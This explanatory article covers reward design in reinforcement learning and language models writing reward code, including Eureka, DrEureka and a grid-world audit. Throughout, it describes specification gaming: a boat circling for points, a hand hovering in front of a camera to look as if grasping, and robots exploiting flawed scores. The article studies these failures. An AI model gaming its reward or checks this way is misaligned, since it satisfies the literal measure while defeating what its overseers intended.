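# Goals and Reward Functions Written by Language Models, and How They Are Gamed

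## Reward functions, specification gaming and the jobs a language model can take

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect larger numbers over time. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function, and for most of the field's history people wrote it by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have given parts of the work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models can write a reward function as a program, grade what an agent did, or propose what it should attempt. The agent then trains on whatever the model produced, including any mistakes.

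### Policies, rewards and returns

At any moment the environment is in some state. For a household robot, the state might be the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects around it. The agent picks an action by means of its policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that gives each available action a probability in each state. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function turns what just happened into a number. A whole run of states and actions is a trajectory, and training pushes the policy toward trajectories with a high discounted return, which Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write as

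$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards r at every time step t, from zero to the last, each multiplied by γ to the power t. Each reward depends on the agent's state, the action it took and the state that followed. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward twenty steps away keeps about 82% of its value when γ is 0.99 and about 1% when γ is 0.8.

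Outcomes depend partly on chance, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of this averaging with a toy driving task. Safe arrival has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks that driver above the parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car, and nothing in the training procedure would reveal this mismatch.

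The simplest reward function gives 1 when the agent finishes the task and 0 otherwise. Agents often learn badly from such sparse rewards, because an agent that never happens to finish the task receives only zeros. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Except in one mathematically restricted form, shaping can change which behaviour scores best.

### The boat race

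The standard example of a reward going wrong comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing quickly, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

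The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have reached by completing the course normally.

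The learning algorithm had worked as designed. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that name for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they locate the cause in how people specified the task. Many researchers call the same thing reward hacking. The game score was a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for what the designers wanted. (Formal definitions add a baseline: Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, for instance, use one under which a policy trained on the proxy must do worse on the true reward than some reference policy.)

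OpenAI suggested several remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or people could rate its runs. It might also be possible to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function that favours finishing, since that is usually the goal of a race. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people want from races, kitchens and robots, so asking one for a reward function resembles this last proposal. The post also warned that a reward function extrapolated by a neural network may give high rewards in situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and this warning applies to language models too.

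### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies for the true rewards in four simulated settings (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), then scored the agents on the true rewards. They sorted the flaws into misweighting (wrong weights), ontological errors (wrong concept) and errors of scope (wrong scope). An imaginary kitchen-tidying robot can illustrate each.

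A reward function can include the right quantities but give them the wrong weights. Suppose a robot earns one point for each item it puts away and loses half a point for each item it breaks. A careful robot that puts away 20 items an hour and breaks none scores 20. A hasty one that puts away 30 and breaks another 10 scores 25, even though the owner would never accept two broken items in exchange for one more put away.

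A wrong concept means the reward measures something other than what the designer intended. Suppose a robot's reward for tidiness is the number of objects that a camera no longer detects on the worktop. The robot can then earn the reward by sweeping the crockery into the bin.

A reward function has the wrong scope when it applies a good measure to too small a part of the world, or for too short a time. If the robot loses a point for every item that is truly out of place, but only in the kitchen, it can avoid the penalty by carrying the mess into the hallway.

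Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with wrong scope. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so these fractions are weak evidence of how often each error does harm elsewhere. Their more important result is that more capable agents can exploit a proxy that less capable ones do not. In one traffic task, cars merged onto a highway, and the proxy replaced average commute time with average speed. Small neural networks let the car they controlled merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose while the people on the ramp never got anywhere. For four of the nine proxies, behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. This also happened where proxy and true reward were strongly and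 positively correlated, so a proxy that agrees with its target on ordinary behaviour can still fail once an agent optimises it hard.

### How people write rewards by hand

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year, recruited from two corporate research divisions and two American universities. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, repeatedly training an agent, looking at what it did and adjusting the reward. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole.

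A second figure often appears alongside the 92%. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the best-known system for writing rewards with a language model, cites the same survey as finding that 89% of practitioners call their rewards sub-optimal. The survey's appendix does not support this. Respondents were asked whether they had seen sub-optimal behaviour after training, and they could tick several answers. Four of the 24 ticked "no", which leaves at most 20, or 83%. The 89% probably comes from counting ticks instead of people, since 31 of the 35 ticks reported some trouble. The reward was also not always to blame, since 11 respondents had dealt with a disappointing agent by changing the learning algorithm or its settings.

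Booth and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence than the survey because it tested the rewards themselves. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in every layout of the grid.

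One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. When these rewards are added up over 200 steps, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink indefinitely. An agent there collects 0.3 at nearly every step, while a walk to the food risks growing thirsty on the way. The values look sensible as ratings of individual states, and most participants (83%) rated states one at a time like this. Only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

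Rewards tuned by trial and error also tend to suit only the set-up they were tuned in. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with each, at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and found the two rankings almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). Help can improve people's choices. In a study of 11 practitioners using the same grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matched a person's ranking raised the rate of choosing a workable reward by 41%. Still, human reward design was a modest standard for a language model to beat.

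### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can write the reward as a program. Given a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, it returns code that computes the reward from quantities such as the distance between a hand and a cup. It can also act as a judge, which takes behaviour or a written account of it and outputs a reward or a preference between two attempts. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the code-writing model an explicit reward model and the judge an implicit one.

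Reward code runs millions of times without another call to the model, and a person can read it and find the faulty line, though *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) cautions that the first draft may be buggy or weak. A judge usually requires a model call for every verdict, and its reasons are harder to inspect, but it can grade things that nobody knows how to compute, such as whether a summary is good. Chatbot developers use judges this way when they replace human raters' preferences between pairs of answers with a model's.

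The remaining job is to set the goal. In the system described in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model reads the task description and the history of states and earlier goals, then writes the next goal as a sentence. The agent's policy takes that sentence as an input alongside the current state. Designers often restrict the goals to instructions that the agent can carry out, though in principle any sentence could be a goal. Other systems leave the choice far more open, but *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that even an agent that invents its own goals works within its instructions, which can be as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

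One model may do all of these jobs in the same system. It might propose "stack the red block on the blue one", write the reward code for it, and then judge from a video whether the agent succeeded. If it gets stacking wrong, it may well make the same mistake at each step.

### From intention to behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes what a designer wants a system to do, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does. Language models add a sentence describing the goal between the designer's intention and the proxy, so the intention leads to a description, the description to a reward, and the reward to behaviour.

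The usual mistake in turning an intention into a goal description is leaving something out. "Tidy up the kitchen" omits that the letters on the table matter and that the cat's bowl should stay where it is. A person fills such gaps without noticing, and a language model will fill many of them too, but with its own guesses. When the model sets the goal, there may be no human intention behind that particular description, only behind the earlier instructions that told the model what sort of goals to produce.

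All three proxy errors can arise when a description is turned into a reward. A model writing code may weight the terms badly, pick a variable that measures the wrong thing, or check only part of the scene. A judge can make the same errors less visibly, and its judgments also depend on what it can see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, that learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, provides more recent evidence. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. On simple manipulation tasks, their ratings followed the benchmark's scores closely (a correlation of 0.78). On tasks of caring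 for a patient, the correlation fell to 0.36, plausibly because video does not show how hard a robot is pressing. The researchers expect models judging from video to have the same difficulty.

Training searches for whatever behaviour scores well, so an earlier mistake in the reward can lead to a boat going in circles. The search can also exploit the simulator, as when a robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned it no reward. Training runs lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples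 than an agent trained on long runs. It had learned a goal that matched the reward only under training conditions, and longer training runs fixed the problem. An agent with this problem scores low on its reward once conditions change, whereas an agent that games its reward scores high.

A success check or fitness score should catch some of these mistakes, but it is also a proxy that somebody derived from the same intention. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the rewards language models now write, train on and revise in a loop typically far surpass human-written ones. This is usually measured by the benchmark's own score. On a benchmark of humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, and human raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies reached comparable scores by hopping backwards and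 by rocking in place. In the patient-care benchmark, a robot tasked with scratching an itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

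## Eureka and DrEureka: reward code written by a model and selected by a score

Eureka, released in 2023 by researchers at Nvidia and three American universities, is the best-known system for writing rewards with a language model. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, writes candidate rewards as Python programs, and Eureka trains a simulated robot on each one. A fitness score, which a person wrote beforehand, measures how well each robot does the task. Eureka sends the highest-scoring program back to GPT-4 to improve. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, applied the method to real robots.

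### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues start from a definition that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave in 2010. A reward design problem has four parts. The world model M contains the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which actions change the state. The set 𝓡 contains every reward function the designer may choose. The learning algorithm 𝒜 takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained on it in M. Finally, the fitness score F takes a policy and returns a number. The designer looks for

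$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

which is the reward function whose trained policy has the highest fitness score. The designer can submit a policy and learn its score, but GPT-4 never receives the formula for F.

R has to guide learning at every step, while F only has to grade the finished policy, so F can be much simpler. For most of Eureka's tasks, F is a yes-or-no test, such as whether two robot hands have lifted a pot to within 5 centimetres of a target position. An agent trained directly on a test like that would get only sparse rewards.

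The designer also decides how large 𝓡 should be. In Language to Rewards, or L2R, a slightly earlier system from Google DeepMind, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, kept it small. They wrote a set of reward terms by hand, and every reward took the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_{i} w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each r measures how far some quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, is from a target value ψ. The function n turns that gap into a penalty, and w is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 chose only the weights and targets. One call took a request such as "do a moonwalk" and filled in a template describing the motion, and another turned that description into function calls that set the weights and targets. A planner then recomputed the robot's best actions at every control step. This involved no reinforcement learning, so a user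 could watch the result immediately and ask for corrections. On 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, L2R succeeded on 90%, compared with 50% for a system that combined ready-made skills.

A model filling in such a template can choose a bad weight or a bad target, but it can reward only quantities that a person has chosen. Eureka removes that restriction, so its 𝓡 is, in effect, every Python function of the simulator's variables.

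### How the search works

GPT-4's prompt contains a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that lists the available variables, such as joint angles and object positions. A script extracts this code. The prompt also includes general advice on writing rewards, but no example of a reward for the task. It requires each program to return the reward's separate components as well as their total.

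GPT-4 then writes 16 programs independently. Some crash, which is one reason to generate so many. If 70% of programs crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 0.7^16, or about 0.3%. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

Eureka trains a new agent on each working program and computes F for each. It sends the best program back to GPT-4 with a written report, called reward reflection, that lists the value of every component, and of F, at about ten points during training. The same advice accompanies each report. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if the agent almost never succeeds. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training, because the agent is not managing to improve it, and shrink any component that is far larger than the others. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

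In one example, the reward for a humanoid robot had a term for speed and a term for keeping the torso high. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the posture term stayed close to 3.3. GPT-4 noted that the posture term had little effect, compressed both terms to bring their values closer together, and added a penalty for using energy. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The score alone would have shown that the original reward was mediocre, but not which line to change.

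After five rounds, the run returns its highest-scoring program. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per task, so a task could use 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 programs, each with its own trained agent. They then trained five new agents on the winning program and averaged the best fitness score that each reached. A run took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. This speed is possible only because the simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel, and training 400 physical robots from scratch to compare reward functions would be infeasible.

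### Results on 29 tasks

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym, Nvidia's robot simulator, and 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands do things like open a bottle or throw an object from one palm to the other. The researchers who designed each task had already written a reward function for it.

According to the paper's abstract, Eureka's rewards outperform the experts' on 83% of the tasks, but that figure includes ties. The body of the paper reports that Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%.

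The average gain was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on F and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extreme. One reward for opening a drawer scored 11.98, which alone would have added about 31 percentage points to the average. The limit makes the 52% figure more conservative, but an average of such uneven results is a poor guide to the gain on a new task.

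The training settings in the comparison had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka got up to 400 attempts at raising F, while the human rewards were used as published, which favored Eureka.

Several further experiments indicate where the gain came from:

- Without the component-by-component report, leaving GPT-4 with only the values of F, the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger for robots with many joints.
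- Writing 32 programs in a single round gave worse results than writing 16, picking the best and writing 16 more. The improvement therefore did not come just from having more attempts.
- With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scores fell but still matched or exceeded the human level on most Isaac tasks.

L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple problems such as balancing a pole, and much worse on complicated ones. Its humanoid reward consisted of three settings (a torso height, a speed and a direction) and had a normalised score of 0. Ma and colleagues had reimplemented L2R so that its rewards trained agents by reinforcement learning instead of steering a planner, and their version had no rounds of feedback. They gave it an advantage by building its reward terms from parts of the human rewards where they could. Even so, Eureka was ahead after its first round, when both systems had used the same number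 of programs.

Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen quickly through many turns, which nobody had previously done with a hand of this kind. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained further, with the same reward, on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin.

### Reading the code

Ma and colleagues argue that Eureka's code is easier to inspect than human code, and they have a point. For a task in which two hands push two blocks to two goals, they print the experts' reward, which contains many disabled fragments of earlier attempts, next to Eureka's short and clearly labelled one. Eureka's code is clear enough that a possible mistake is easy to spot. It measures one object's position against both goals, while the experts' code uses a different block for each.

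A reviewer cannot simply compare Eureka's rewards with familiar ones. Ma and colleagues took the steps that agents made while training on Eureka's rewards in the Isaac tasks, calculated the reward that Eureka's function and the human-written function would give each step, and correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks, which is good evidence that GPT-4 was not reproducing rewards it had memorised. A few correlations were negative even though the agents outscored those trained on the human reward. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

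A low correlation could also have other causes. The human reward may include terms, such as one for energy use, that F ignores and GPT-4 left out. Or the new program may contain errors that do no harm in training. Two of the negatively correlated rewards show how much the causes can vary.

The drawer reward, which has a correlation of −0.30, is easy to follow. It gives the robot e^(20x) when the drawer is open by x. At an opening of 0.39, where F counts the task as done, that is about 2,400 per step, while the terms for approaching and grasping the handle never exceed 1 each. The reward therefore puts almost no constraint on how the robot opens the drawer.

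The other reward, for a hand that must turn an object to a target orientation, has a correlation of −0.26. It reached a normalised score of 1.45, well above the human reward, but its rotation term is very hard to justify. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and flipping all four signs leaves the orientation unchanged. The program multiplies each of the object's numbers by the target's matching number and treats the sum of the products as a distance. By the printed formula, an object in the target orientation earns either 1 or about 1.65, depending on which signs the simulator uses, and an object half a turn from the target also earns 1. A comment beside the line gives the sum's range as 0 to 1, although it can fall to −1.

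A different program for the same hand has a simpler fault. GPT-4 added what it called "a penalty for large angular velocities", which applies to rotation speeds above 5. For a speed ω above that threshold, the program subtracts e^(−10(ω − 5)), which is nearly 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.01 at 5.5. The penalty therefore almost disappears at the high speeds it should discourage. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so the search kept the change.

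In each of these programs, the names and comments describe a sensible reward, but the formula computes something else. A reviewer who reads mainly the names and comments will approve the code, and a rising score gives nobody a reason to look closer. Even readable code can reward an agent for steps that achieve nothing.

Careful reading catches some errors. In one experiment, described below, a person noticed that GPT-4 had silently dropped a penalty it had added a round earlier, and asked GPT-4 to restore it. The same program is also supposed to penalise the robot for having both feet off the ground, but it checks the wrong two entries in a list of 108 numbers that describe the robot's state. Counting through the simulator's code shows that those entries hold the forces on two joints, and that the readings from the force sensors begin 21 places later. A reviewer has to check the reward against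 the simulator line by line to find that error.

### The specification moves up to the fitness score

Eureka automates the writing of the reward function R, but people still wrote the score F for all 29 tasks, so they still had to specify what they wanted, in F instead of R. Eureka searches for reward functions that lead to a high F, much as the agent searches for behaviour with a high R. If F omits something that people care about, the search does not favour rewards that protect it. If a faulty reward happens to produce behaviour that F scores too highly, the search will select that reward.

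Some of Eureka's fitness scores have the flaws that the previous section described in rewards. In one task, two hands are meant to hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from the kettle into the bucket. F is 1 when the kettle's spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, and 0 otherwise. F does not measure water, so it is a case of the wrong concept. In an experiment that used the experts' reward as a starting point, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka raised success on this task from 11% to 91%. This is a large improvement in bringing the spout to the bucket, but it does not show whether any water was poured.

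The error is worse in two of the door tasks, whose descriptions both ask for an open door to be closed. The F printed for one requires a quantity called the door-handle distance to be more than 0.5, and the F printed for the other requires it to be less than 0.5. Whatever this distance measures, at least one of the scores must reward the opposite of its description. If GPT-4 writes some programs that close the door and some that open it, the search keeps whichever kind F favours, and the results record it as a success.

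Results measured by the score F cannot reveal errors in F. Training five new agents on each winning program guards against a lucky training run, since all five are unlikely to be lucky, but it doesn't guard against a flaw in F, because F also grades the new agents.

A toy calculation shows how much selection could inflate a score. Suppose each candidate's fitness score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best of 400 candidates would then score about 4.2 of those standard deviations above the average, and on average half of that lead would be real quality and half would be error. The search would find a much better reward than a random draw, but the score would overstate the improvement by a factor of two. Real candidates are not independent draws, and real errors rarely fit these assumptions, but any search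 that picks the highest score tends to select for error as well as quality.

Using F, the score that selects among reward programs, to specify the task still has advantages. A correct test for whether a bottle is open is much easier to write than a reward that teaches a robot to open one. The search also optimizes F less heavily than an agent optimizes its reward R, because Eureka computes F for a few hundred candidates while each agent collects R over millions of steps. A flaw in F therefore matters only if some program that GPT-4 would plausibly write leads an agent to exploit it.

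The purpose of a detailed reward, however, is to make a high F reachable. An agent trained directly on a yes-or-no test may be too clumsy to exploit it, but a well-shaped reward makes the agent more capable, and Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents can exploit proxies that weaker ones do not. Better language models should widen the range of rewards worth trying, which makes the quality of F more important.

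Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that the score F must exist and be easy for people to define. They give running "in a stable gait" as an example of something hard to express mathematically. Several reward designers from 2025 and 2026 drop or replace the score.

### Twenty viewers and two runners

The humanoid task shows what F can miss. The task is to make the robot run as fast as possible, and F measures how far forward it moves at each step. Neither the task description nor F specifies how the robot should run.

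Ma and colleagues repeated the procedure on this task with a person in place of the automatic report. GPT-4 wrote one program per round instead of 16, for a total of five, and the person watched the trained robot and commented in plain language. The first robot moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running instead, so GPT-4 added terms for alternating legs and an upright torso, but the next robot waddled like a duck with its torso very low. After another comment, the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next revision left out the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back.

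Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with human comments and one of the robot trained on the Eureka reward that scored highest on F. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with comments, even though it was about 26% slower (5.58 against 7.53). If the viewers had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked that robot only about 2% of the time.

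F ranks these robots in the opposite order from most of the viewers. A search that maximises F would have discarded the reward that people liked better, and the problem would not have shown up in the fitness scores without people watching the robots. The human procedure also needed only five programs and four short comments, compared with up to 400 programs for the search.

The experiment covered only one task and one pair of videos. The viewers judged how the running looked, and they may have had different ideas of what the robots were for. Someone who wanted only speed would be right to choose the faster one, which matched the description exactly. The omission began in the description and carried over into F. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a score can match the written goal and still favour behaviour that most people like less.

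### DrEureka on a real robot

A physical robot provides a more demanding check, because it obeys real physics whatever the score in simulation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. The task was to walk forward at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. All training took place in simulation, where the fitness score at each step was

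$$e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$$

with v the forward speed in metres per second. The score is 1 at exactly the target speed and about 0.37 at 1.5 or 2.5.

Simulators get many physical details slightly wrong, so engineers often use domain randomisation, which means randomly varying properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training. A policy that copes with all the variations is more likely to work in the real world. Choosing suitable ranges for these properties usually takes a lot of manual tuning.

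DrEureka automates the transfer of a policy from simulation to a real robot in three stages. It first runs Eureka, with safety instructions added to the task description, to obtain a reward and an initial policy. It then tests that policy while changing one physical property at a time, to find the range of values over which it still works. Finally, GPT-4 receives those ranges and chooses which properties to vary during training, and by how much. For friction, the tests gave a range from 0 to 10, and in one printed example GPT-4 narrowed it to between 0.5 and 5. GPT-4 wrote 16 such sets of ranges. Ma and colleagues trained policies with each set and tried them all on the real robot.

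| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human design | Yes, ranges chosen by people | – | 1.32 |
| Plain Eureka, no safety instruction | No | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| DrEureka's reward, with safety instruction | No | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's reward, with safety instruction | Yes, average over 16 sets of ranges | – | 1.66 |

The best of the 16 sets reached 1.83 m/s on the real robot. The average, 1.66 m/s, is fairer to compare with the human design because it does not depend on picking a winner after seeing the results. It is 26% above the human design, though results varied a lot between trials (the standard deviations were 0.25 and 0.44). The DrEureka paper attaches less importance to the exact ranking than to the fact that the automated method works on a real robot.

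The most informative result is plain Eureka's 0.0 on the real track, where its robot fell on its face at the starting line. The robot had been the faster of the two measured in simulation, but it had learned to move there on three feet while dragging its hip along the ground, a gait that did not work under real physics.

Plain Eureka lacked both the safety instruction and the randomised physics, so its failure alone does not identify the cause. The robot that walked at 1.21 m/s also trained without randomised physics, using the same learning algorithm and simulator, and differed only in its reward. The missing randomisation therefore cannot fully explain why plain Eureka's robot fell, and the reward must account for much of the difference. Adding randomisation raised the average speed from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s.

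Each of these rewards came from a single search, and another search without the safety instruction might by luck have found a reward that worked on the real robot. But the code of the two rewards makes luck a less likely explanation for their different results.

### How a safety instruction changed the reward

Without the safety instruction, the prompt only asked for a reward to make the robot run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The winning program was

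$$R = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,|\Delta a| - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert$$

where Δa is the change in the robot's commands since the previous step and ω is how fast its body is rotating. It pays for speed and charges for jerky commands and for spinning or tumbling. Nothing in it concerns the height of the body or the position of the legs, so a robot could drag its hip at no cost as long as it did so steadily.

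The longer prompt explained that the policy would run on a real robot and should be as steady as possible. It asked for the torso to stay near a height of 0.34 metres and the body to stay level, and for the legs to move smoothly and avoid the limits of their joints. The reward that resulted was

$$R = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5\lVert g-g_0\rVert} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1\lVert\Delta a\rVert}$$

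Here h is the torso's height in metres, the difference between g and g₀ measures how far the body tilts, and L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

The program now has a term for each of the person's requests. It multiplies its terms, whereas the other program adds them, which lets extra speed make up for bad posture. With multiplication, every term has to be reasonably high. A torso 10 centimetres too low cuts the reward by 39%, and a single joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero, however fast the robot is going.

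The fitness score, F, had no safety terms. If each robot had held its average simulated speed, the one that dragged its hip would have scored 0.89 per step, and the one that later walked in reality would have scored 0.70. So F ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues anticipated this problem. Overworking the motors or moving unnaturally can often raise the score in simulation, they explain, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

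The safety instruction changes which programs GPT-4 writes, but selection still depends on the score F. Among the 16 programs in a round, one with weaker safety terms wins if its robot tracks the target speed best. The instruction also has to come from someone who knows what can go wrong. A person supplied the torso height and thought of the joint limits, and GPT-4 turned that knowledge into code. DrEureka's prompt for teaching the robot to balance on a yoga ball told GPT-4 to put safety ahead of performance, but also to keep the scale of the terms that restrain movement small.

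People sometimes have to repair the score as well. In another DrEureka task, a robot hand turned a cube in its palm, and the simulator's inaccuracies sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed. Ma and colleagues therefore set a target of about 0.25 radians per second in the prompt and gave no extra credit in the fitness score for exceeding it. Without this cap, a reward that led to false readings could have scored highest. On the real hand, DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the policy from the human design. DrEureka's average policy turned it 4.67 radians but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the policy from the human design held it for the full 20.

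## An audit of model-written rewards in grid worlds

Eureka returns only the best of its reward programs, so we can learn little from its results about a typical one. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward programs that had not been filtered by such a search. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write reward code, then trained agents with it. They also tested whether the model could repair its code when given the results.

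The study covers 13 simulated environments: nine small grid-world games, two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, and two in which a simulated body runs or hops. The games are the most informative because each one records whether the agent has won, independently of the reward code. If a program rewards the wrong behaviour, the agent earns a high reward but wins few games.

### A key, a door and a goal

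The games come from MiniGrid, a free software library. In one of them, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. It sees only a patch of seven by seven squares. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up or open the door. The documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the reward for winning as

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}$$

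A quick win therefore earns nearly 1, a very slow one earns about 0.1, and an agent that runs out of time gets 0. The reward is very sparse, because an agent that starts by acting at random will hardly ever do everything in the right order.

Wang and colleagues compared five ways of training:

- With no shaping, the agent trained on the game's own reward.
- With one-shot code, Haiku read a description of the game and wrote a single Python function, which could add bonuses to the game's reward at every step.
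- With refined code, Haiku revised its function up to three times. Before each revision, an agent trained on the current version for 500 episodes (an episode is one attempt at the game). Haiku then received its code, the agent's success rate and average reward, an automatic diagnosis and a list of common mistakes.
- With hand-written shaping, a person chose the bonuses.
- With a novelty bonus, the agent earned extra reward for unfamiliar situations, whatever the task.

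In every case, a new agent then trained for 3,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of the last 100 episodes that the agent won, averaged over ten runs. Each run with model-written code had its own reward program.

| Game | No shaping | One-shot code | Refined code | Hand-written | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
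| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On DoorKey-8×8, the larger version of the game, one-shot code raised success from 2.3% to 58.3%, and refinement raised it to 97.6%. The one-shot runs had a standard deviation of 47.3 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so most runs must have either nearly solved the game or nearly failed. To find out how much of this variation was luck in training, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of the programs, using the same five random seeds for each. The choice of program accounted for about 96% of the variation in success.

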